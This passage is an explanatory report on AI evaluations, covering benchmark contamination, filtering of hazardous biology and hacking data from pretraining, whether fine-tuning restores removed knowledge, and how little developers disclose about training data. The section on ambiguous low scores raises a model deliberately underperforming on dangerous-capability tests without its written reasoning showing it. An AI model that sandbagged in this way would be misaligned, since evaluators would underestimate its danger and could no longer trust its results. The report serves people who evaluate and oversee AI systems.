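The same adjustment would be harder to make for a dangerous-capability test, because an outside evaluator usually can't fine-tune a closed model, and practice on hazardous tasks could make the model more dangerous. But the result suggests that evaluators could miss danger in models whose weights are public. A model may score badly only because it has not practiced the format, and anyone who downloads it can give it that practice at little expense. For such models, the score after fine-tuning may be the better guide to what a malicious user could achieve.

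### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

Even a short disclosure about training data can change how people interpret a score. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles designed to test how well a system learns something new. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of non-public tasks, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also reported that OpenAI had disclosed training this version on 75% of the 400 public training tasks.

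Training on the public tasks broke no rule, since they exist for that purpose and the scored tasks were different. But it made it unclear how much of the score came from practice with this type of puzzle. ARC Prize said at the time that it had not tested a version of the model without that training.

In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested the publicly released o3, which OpenAI said had not been trained on ARC-AGI data. It scored 41% at its low effort setting and 53% at medium, lower than the earlier preview version of o3. The difference cannot be attributed to training on ARC-AGI data alone, because the released model was also smaller and used less computation. A fair comparison would need two versions of the same model that differed only in whether they were trained on that data.

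### Practice environments that resemble the test

Reinforcement learning can give a model the same kind of practice for agent tasks, as with the practice break-ins mentioned earlier. If those exercises share the tools, layout and scoring rule of an evaluator's private ones, the model may gain real hacking skill, but it may also learn habits that help only in such exercises, such as looking where designers tend to hide the flag.

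Researchers who study animal cognition have long faced this problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts tests from that field to AI, explains that these researchers interpret a result in light of the animal's previous training and familiarity with the experimental setup. They also try to rule out other ways the animal could have learned to succeed.

A search for copied test items does not show how much a model was trained on the kind of work being tested. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes an unusually thorough search, which compared all 1,535 tasks used to train an agent with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a search can find a reused or reworded task. But some of the benchmarks test command-line work, and extensive training on that work could raise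 those scores even if the search found no overlap.

An evaluator needs to know which kinds of task the model practiced, how many of each, and with what tools and scoring rules. The evaluator also needs to know whether the developer based any of those tasks on published examples of the evaluator's test, or used scores on that test to decide when to stop training.

*GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience, sets out how its training tasks relate to its test tasks. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business. The paper specifies which scored parts of the test tasks have a counterpart in training, what knowledge should carry over, and what changes. It warns that if the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure directly, improvement might only mean that the agent had reused a template. If a developer provided a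 similar account for a hacking exercise, an evaluator could score the exercise's familiar and unfamiliar parts separately.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

With access to the training data and the model's weights, researchers can look for the documents behind a particular answer. An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training:

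influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ · g_document

Each g is a gradient, a list showing how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the log-probability of the answer or the document. H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change together. For a model with 35 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, ranking about 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For simple mathematics problems, the answer was usually not in the most influential documents. The same documents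 tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type, and they often demonstrated a method, for example in a formula or code.

This is some of the most direct evidence that models can learn a procedure from text and apply it to new numbers. But it covers only three simple kinds of mathematics problem, and influence functions only approximate the effect of retraining without a document. The documents also contained just 2.5 billion tokens. K2-Horizon's pretraining data contains 15.1 trillion, about 6,000 times as many, and calculating a gradient for every document in it would take roughly as much computation as training the model again.

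OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, needs much less computation because it looks only for exact matches. It takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long passages that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It can search about 4.6 trillion tokens within seconds because the institute indexed the data in advance. A long match suggests recall, but it does not prove that the model learned the passage from that document. Recall is also possible without a match, since the model may paraphrase text from its training data. Outside evaluators can't use either method on a closed model, but its developer could run both and share the results.

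### When recall is itself dangerous

In tests of dangerous capabilities, contamination does not matter when the test item is itself the hazard, because a memorized answer can then do as much harm as a derived one. The memorized laboratory protocol mentioned earlier is one example. Another is a memorized attack on a widely used program, which could work on any computer whose owner has not installed the fix. Removing such answers from a score because they were recalled would understate the danger.

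The argument is weaker when the item stands in for a wider body of knowledge. Suppose a test samples 100 of the 10,000 hazardous facts in a field. A model that trained on the test can correctly state 90 of the 100, but only 40% of the other 9,900. That makes 4,050 of the 10,000 facts, or about 41%, while its score suggests 90%. The 90 facts it memorized are a real hazard, but the evaluator would greatly overestimate how many of the others it can state.

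The argument also fails when the danger comes from a skill. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a chemistry student follows a published procedure for making aspirin and gets an impure product. A model that knows only the written procedure may not be able to say what went wrong. Testing whether a model can give the steps therefore measures a different kind of help from testing whether it can diagnose the problem, and recall makes the diagnosis test overstate danger more than the steps test.

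A model may recall a fact on a test without being able to give it to a user. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able, during training, to retrieve facts in different question formats. When the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could also select it as a multiple-choice answer by the expected point in 72.3% of the cases examined, but could complete a sentence with it in only 31.9%. A multiple-choice test of hazardous facts may therefore credit a model with facts that it cannot yet state unaided. An evaluator can check by asking for the same facts in open questions, and should count a correct answer to these as dangerous even if the model memorized it.

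## How can a claim that hazardous data was removed be checked?

Some developers filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data because a model cannot recall facts it never learned. An outside evaluator can check a developer's claim to have done this by examining the filter's errors or by testing what the model knows, but both kinds of evidence are easy to misread.

### How a filter works

Having a large language model read every document in a pretraining corpus would cost too much, so filters usually begin with a cheaper method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter in unusual detail. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, filtered about 410 million web documents to remove biology knowledge related to weapons.

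The first filter was a keyword screen. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the topics to be removed, and further checks cut the list to 6,178 terms. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further review.

A classifier, here a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled documents, then scored each remaining document, and the filter removed those above a threshold. Some of the classifier's training examples were papers rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, because hazardous knowledge also appears outside papers. In the data for the last stage of training, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of documents, and a much stricter one of 0.0105 removed 5%.

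The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining documents, because deleting a document doesn't change a model already trained on it. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword screen flagged. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million.

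### What a filter's error rates mean

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 400,000, are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of them removes 380,000 and leaves 20,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents, it discards about 20 million of those, and only one removed document in 54 is actually hazardous. A developer can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but the other kind then increases, as in these invented cases:

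| Threshold | Hazardous caught | Harmless flagged | Hazardous left | Harmless discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.5% | 80,000 | 2 million |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Strict | 99% | 15% | 4,000 | 60 million |

Error rates measured on one set of documents may not hold for another. The keyword screen in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labeled test set. But most of the hazardous documents in that set were papers from the collection the keywords came from, or rewritten versions of such papers, and the web pages in the set were ones the screen had already flagged. The 98% figure is therefore little help in estimating how often the screen would miss a hazardous forum post written in everyday words.

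In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had no labeled documents, so they graded their classifiers on text that language models had written for the purpose. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the smaller model. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

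Even an exact count of the hazardous documents left behind would not show what the model learned from them. The 20,000 documents in the example could be copies of one encyclopedia article or 20,000 different laboratory protocols. A filter also tends to miss the same kinds of text, such as documents in a language missing from the filter's training examples, so the model may learn one topic well and another hardly at all. The experiments with planted test items also showed that how much a model retains depends on repetition, timing and model size.

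A model can also learn from fragments inside documents that a filter would let through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through its English training documents. They add that some documents strengthen an unwanted ability without containing any of the knowledge the filter targets.

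### Testing models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of their filters by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the public multiple-choice set mentioned earlier.

Many of those questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models all answered the same 32% of questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model is never shown the options together and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would get 25% on either version.

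| Filtering | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword screen only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword screen, with classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the evaluator scored the options separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, either because they had kept some knowledge or because they could spot the most likely option.

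The filtered models might have scored lower because they lacked hazardous knowledge, or only because the filter had removed practice with the test format. To find out which, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after screening the questions for hazardous biology. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, which makes lost knowledge the better explanation.

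Scores can also rise without any new knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on falsified versions of biology papers. This often raised the models' scores, although false text should not teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect when they filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

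1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on ordinary science, general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. By the same calculation, the two filters in the table above removed 42% and 50% of the above-chance accuracy on multiple choice, though the comparison is rough because the models and question sets differed. An evaluator who reads that filtering cut hazardous knowledge by a third should ask for the raw scores, because the one-third cut here was a drop of 2.9 points from an already low score.

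Filtering can remove individual words and phrases (token filtering) instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested both approaches on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous biology, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation, and the model trained with token filtering only as well as one trained with one seven-thousandth. Both effects grew with model size, and both filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

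None of these experiments tried to remove hacking skill, which would probably be harder to separate from ordinary programming.

### Whether further training brings the knowledge back

If a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it on the material its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models this way, using papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to this training after about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the amount needed to undo the post-training safeguards they were compared with.

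Overcoming that resistance costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation for such a run costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, but argue that suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. Even the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and its accompanying papers, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce. How much the difficulty of getting text protects a model depends on whether the removed material is easy to find elsewhere.

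Later experiments found less resistance. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing post-training unlearning, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. After document filtering alone, the largest model needed training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

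Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defense. Every so often during pretraining, they made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The model now needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, 20 times as many as before, and the added defense did little harm to its general ability.

The 100,000 tokens and the 300 million tokens are hard to compare because the studies measured different abilities in models of different sizes. One measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model learns their vocabulary and style, before it learns many facts. O'Brien and colleagues measured how often models answered questions correctly, and their models were more than six times larger. A developer that calls its filter resistant to fine-tuning should say which ability it measured and how hard it tried to restore that ability.

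### What developers have claimed about their language models

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, is one of the few cases where a developer has reported some evidence about its own filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI screened the pretraining data for hazardous biology with the filters it had used for GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI also roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets.

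The OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. After they trained o4-mini to stop refusing hazardous questions, the two models did about equally well on biology, which suggests that the reduction had little effect. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hazard filter, because the researchers do not make clear whether o4-mini's data had gone through it, and the models differed in other ways. But it shows that a developer's claim to have reduced biology data can be true even if the model is not noticeably worse at biology.

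OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability level. This result is more useful than a description of the filter to someone deciding whether to release the weights.

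Other claims are vaguer. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names the kinds of tools OpenAI used and adds that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several such statements in 2025 and found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, how it did so or how well it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies could be filtering thoroughly, "and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

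The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. It also reports filtering for harmful content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. An evaluator therefore can't assume from a general statement about "harmful content" that a developer removed virology or instructions for making weapons.

### Biological sequence models

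Developers of biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, make more specific claims about what they removed. Databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so a developer can exclude a whole group of organisms by name.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes two claims that hazardous training data was removed. The first is that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The second is that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences found only in viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

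Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on excluded sequences to test whether the missing ability would return. They then tested the model on a prediction task relevant to misuse, using a virus that was not in its training data. Its score rose from about 0.5 to 0.59 on the AUC scale described earlier, where 0.5 is guessing. A tool built for that task scored 0.8. The ability had returned only in part, but the researchers may have underestimated how much could return, because technical limits forced them to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could process.

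Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how well Evo 2 could rank mutations in human viruses by their effects, on a scale where 0 means no relation to laboratory results and 1 means a perfect match. Further training raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Simple statistical models could also extract some information about mutations' effects from Evo 2's internal numbers without changing Evo 2, so the low original score had understated how much of this information the model contained.

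The filter was more effective for viruses distantly related to those used in later training. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on some viruses, its predictions quickly improved for closely related species they had held back, but improved much less, or not at all, for more distant groups.

Neither study had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had originally removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, made that comparison possible by training their own protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the score for ranking mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size.

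The effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for most of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and some others showed almost no loss on the mutation task. An evaluator who sees only an average could conclude that a filter had worked on viruses it barely affected.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computation, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure how well the models predict, not whether they can cause harm.

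### Why a low score is ambiguous

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and trained it further on biology, it scored above the human expert baseline. An evaluator who saw only the zero could have attributed it to the filtering of hazardous training data.

Weak prompting and deliberate underperformance can mislead an evaluator in the same way. The following checks can help tell these causes apart from missing knowledge, although none is decisive alone:

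| Cause of the low score | Using a version without refusals | Adding solved examples to the prompt | Fine-tuning on harmless questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | Stays low | Changes little | Changes little |
| Refusal | Rises | May rise | May rise |
| Weak prompting | Changes little | Rises | Often rises |
| Deliberate underperformance | May stay low | May stay low | May rise |

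A version of the model without refusals is the most useful thing to request first. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use it, with the developer's external filters off, to estimate the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. They add that access to the model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish refusal and apparent underperformance from a real limit. But a model may not write down why it answered badly, so reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance doesn't rule it out.

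Fine-tuning can also show whether a developer removed knowledge or only suppressed it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions did not change. Models protected by Circuit-Breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the processing of hazardous text, quickly began to answer correctly. Encyclopedia text was unlikely to have taught them the answers, so they must have already had the knowledge. Fine-tuning on hazardous material is harder to interpret, because a rising score may reflect new learning. The evaluator then needs to compare the model with an unfiltered one, or at least with one known to lack the knowledge.

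Training an unfiltered copy of a frontier model just for this comparison would be very expensive. A developer could instead train two small models, one on a sample of its filtered data and one on a sample of its unfiltered data, and share the results. This would test the filter, although the filter's effect might be larger or smaller in the full model.

### Checking the filter itself

Evidence about the filter helps because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. An evaluator should ask for the filter's measured error rates, a description of the documents used to measure them, and samples of the text that passed it. The developer should also say which stages of training it filtered, since hazardous text can re-enter during post-training.

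Finding no hazardous documents in a random sample of what passed the filter is weak evidence that they were removed. In the earlier example, about 380 million documents passed and 20,000 of them were hazardous, or one in 19,000. An evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have only a 5% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would be consistent with as many as 1.1 million hazardous documents passing, which is more hazardous documents than the corpus contained before filtering.

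Sampling is more efficient where mistakes are likely, such as among documents that scored just below the threshold or passed despite containing several keywords. Samples of the removed documents are also useful because they show what the developer counted as hazardous.

An evaluator can estimate the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches by giving the developer known examples to mix into the corpus before filtering. If the filter catches 380 of 400, its catch rate is 95%, give or take about 2 points. If the corpus contained 400,000 hazardous documents, between 11,000 and 29,000 would remain after filtering. The estimate holds only if the planted documents resemble the real ones, including those in other languages and informal styles.

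Evaluators' own searches also have errors. When EleutherAI and the nonprofit OpenMined let an outsider search a private dataset for three biological agents, the keyword method missed 21% to 43% of the relevant documents.

### Web search and reasoning from general science

A filter limits what a model remembers, but a model that can search the web needs to remember less. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding Circuit-Breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood further training together with the supplied text.

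The researchers reply that a person who can find a document through a model's search tool could often find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact on a public page, but less so when a model can find twenty papers, work out which apply and explain them to a beginner. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests.

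A filtered model may also fill some of the gaps in its knowledge from general science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models can infer facts from scattered pieces of their training data. It leaves open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that passed a filter, and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found a partial effect of this kind. Extra training on measurements of non-viral proteins raised the filtered model's mutation score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored 0.091 higher.

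However, filtering had more effect in larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues. If general science could easily replace the missing data, filtering's effect should have shrunk as the models improved. But the largest models in those experiments had 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in frontier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Removing most of virology may therefore have a more lasting effect than removing a few alarming topics and leaving the related science, although it also hinders legitimate researchers more.

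AI agents could also weaken filtering by doing the engineering needed to retrain a model. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that a safeguard that relies on attackers lacking this expertise will eventually only raise their costs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that filtering a biological model's training data slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it if the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data or to the models themselves.

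Filtering is a more reliable safeguard in a closed model, because the developer controls both fine-tuning and the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could even give trusted users a database of the removed material and withhold it from everyone else. If a model will have search when deployed, an evaluator should run the hazardous-knowledge test without search, for evidence about the filter, and again with search, for a better estimate of the help a user would get.

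## What do developers disclose about their training data?

Most of the checks described so far depend on facts that only the developer has, such as what a filter removed or which tasks a model was trained on. Few developers publish those facts. External evaluators may learn more in confidence, but when they publish accounts of what they received, they mention little about training data.

### Who reports overlap

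The count of 9 developers out of 30 mentioned earlier used a lenient rule. Zhang and colleagues scored each developer's latest flagship model with benchmark results published before September 2024 as 1 or 0. A model scored 1 if its training data was public, because outsiders could then measure the overlap with benchmarks themselves. It also scored 1 if the developer had published specific overlap figures for public benchmarks and clearly described the method. Filtering a benchmark out of the data before training counted as reporting zero overlap. Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether a developer's method was sound.

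Four models qualified through open data and five through published analyses: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Apple Intelligence, and Palmyra X from the company Writer. The paper's table lists the other 21 of the 30 models, though its text gives their number as 23. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not qualify because Google had given too little detail about its method. Zhang and colleagues found no analysis for the other 20, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

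Only six developers would have passed without prompting. Zhang and colleagues wrote to every developer that had scored 0, and three supplied the missing information. The developer Writer ran the researchers' script over its pretraining and instruction-tuning data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report. Apple specified which 12 of its 24 benchmarks it had filtered out of its training data. Developers will sometimes provide missing information when asked, so an evaluator has good reason to ask.

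Even the developers that passed left gaps. OpenAI's overlap analysis covered 6 of the 8 public tests on which it reported GPT-4's results, and Alibaba's covered 8 of 14. The benchmarks listed for Meta, Alibaba and Apple test general abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and coding. For someone testing the same models for hacking or virology, these analyses show that the developer could run an overlap search, but not what a search for their own test would find.

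### Why stricter surveys found nobody

Two later surveys used a stricter rule, and no developer met it. The first, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models, from training data and computing power to effects on society. To earn the point for train-test overlap, a company had to report the overlap and its general method for every capability test whose results it published. GPT-4 would have failed this rule because of the two tests that OpenAI left out.

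The index is the best available comparison of companies whose models are closed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI did except a reward program for reporting flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Neither of those would help an evaluator interpret a score.

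The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the change in companies' behavior by an unknown amount, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the criteria and added companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

A developer that releases its model's weights may still describe the training data poorly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 on the index. The other four companies in the middle group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged about 40.

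In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's pretraining criteria to 41 open model releases from 17 families, using documents available by late August 2026. Of these releases, 27 had public weights but little else. The other 14 also came with training code and enough information to obtain the data. No release met the criterion for overlap, and only three met the one for domain composition, meaning the shares of the data from different subjects or kinds of source. Size was much better documented, with an adequate figure available for 37 releases.

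| Survey | Models covered | What earned credit for overlap | Number that earned it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flagship models of 30 developers, open and closed | Public training data, or figures and a method for some public benchmarks | 9 |
| Wan and colleagues | Flagship models of 13 companies, open and closed | Figures and a method for every capability test reported | 0 |
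| Islam and Zaman | 41 releases of open models | The same, for pretraining data only | 0 |

Islam and Zaman give a zero when the documents do not meet the full requirement, so a developer that scored zero may still have measured overlap and even published something useful. Llama 3.1 got a 0 from them and a 1 from Zhang and colleagues based on the same report, in which Meta describes its method and gives results for many benchmarks but not all. The fully open models also got zeros, although anyone can search their training data.

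The criterion for domain composition is similarly strict. Meta reported that about 50% of Llama 3.1's pretraining data was general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Islam and Zaman judged these categories too broad. Yet a developer could meet the criterion by giving rough shares for categories such as news, social media and code, and an evaluator could not determine from those shares how much virology or exploit code was in the training data.

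In both strict surveys, the overlap rule covers only tests whose results the developer itself reports. A company could therefore earn the point without checking for overlap with a test that an external evaluator wrote.

### Less disclosure in later releases

Islam and Zaman also compared disclosure between successive releases in the same model family. It fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. DeepSeek's first three releases in the sample each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Microsoft's Phi models scored 5, then 9, 7 and 3.

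A developer's newer reports can score higher in total yet leave out details that matter more to an evaluator than those they add. In its report on the first Llama model, Meta named seven data sources and gave the share of each, including 67% from the web archive Common Crawl and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. An outsider could at least have searched those sources for a test's questions. Neither of the later Llama reports in the sample has an equivalent list. Llama 3.1 still scored 8 to Llama 2's 6, mainly because Meta better explained how it had processed the data.

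Some of the decline may be an artifact of the scoring method. Islam and Zaman scored the documents that existed in 2026, so developers had had more time to document older models. A later release got credit for earlier documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a fact that was still true but not restated counted as a loss. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring. Both researchers then checked every score, but the second worked from records that the first had already reviewed, so an error could have survived both checks. They chose the sample themselves and left out closed models and all post-training data, so even a perfect score of 24 would have left a large gap in what is known about training data.

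### What system cards add

For a closed model, the system card is usually the main public document about safety. The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one sentence about the data. In it, OpenAI writes that it trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest of the section explains in general terms how reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning.

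An evaluator can conclude from this that OpenAI filtered the data in some way. The section gives no sources, proportions, knowledge cutoff or figure for overlap with any test. It also does not specify whether OpenAI applied the hazardous-biology filter it had used for GPT-4o and gpt-oss. If the model scored low on a virology test, an evaluator could not use the section to judge whether missing knowledge was a likely cause.

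Nine months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed slightly more about GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three kinds of source: the public internet, outside partners, and users and human trainers. Those categories would fit almost any large commercial model, so evaluators lost little when OpenAI later disclosed less. Still, the change is in the same direction as the declines Islam and Zaman found in open models.

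OpenAI publishes some further information in a separate document required by EU law, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It covers the types and quantities of training data. OpenAI also says there that the model is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. This statement is useful because a fine-tuned model would inherit whatever its predecessor had memorized, but it does not rule out distillation, which could also pass on test answers from an older model. The summary also applies to all later releases of the model. Unless OpenAI updates it for each release, an evaluator could not use it to find out whether, say, OpenAI had trained a newer version on thousands of additional hacking exercises.

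Other parts of the GPT-6 Astra card give more helpful details on how tests relate to training. OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals, and used other AI models to write many of them. In each of its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. If the model resisted familiar attackers much better than the unfamiliar one, that would suggest its resistance was narrow. Evaluators of hacking skill could use a similar disclosure of which test exercises came from the same sources as the training tasks.

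In the card's overview, OpenAI also attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but doesn't specify there what it changed. The change could matter for interpreting the tests if, for example, the new data described similar tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, so it evidently considered such information relevant.

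OpenAI has also tried to avoid the problem by using recent material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, describes ExploitBench, an internal OpenAI test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. It presents the test as an answer to the objection that models have already seen the historical vulnerabilities used in such tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

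How well this design excludes recall depends on whether the vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data was collected. noze dates the test to June–August 2026, and OpenAI released the model on September 3. If the vulnerabilities became public in those months, pretraining had probably ended before most of them appeared. Reinforcement learning may have continued longer, and its practice tasks could have drawn on recent vulnerabilities. To rule this out, an evaluator would need the latest date of the data used at each training stage, which the card's data section does not provide.

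Zhang and colleagues found no contamination analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic has since published more on the subject, including the filter for Claude Opus 4.5 and the memorization screen for Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned earlier. Because Anthropic had described the filter, Spiesberger and colleagues could test it and show that it caught few duplicates. A statement that the company had removed test items would have sounded more reassuring but given evaluators less information.

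Google's open Gemma models give some idea of what the company discloses about training data. Islam and Zaman scored the first three generations 5, 5 and 4 out of 24. None met the criterion for domain composition, so although Google reported "considerable safety filtering" for Gemma 3, it did not adequately describe which subjects remained in the data.

### What external evaluators are told

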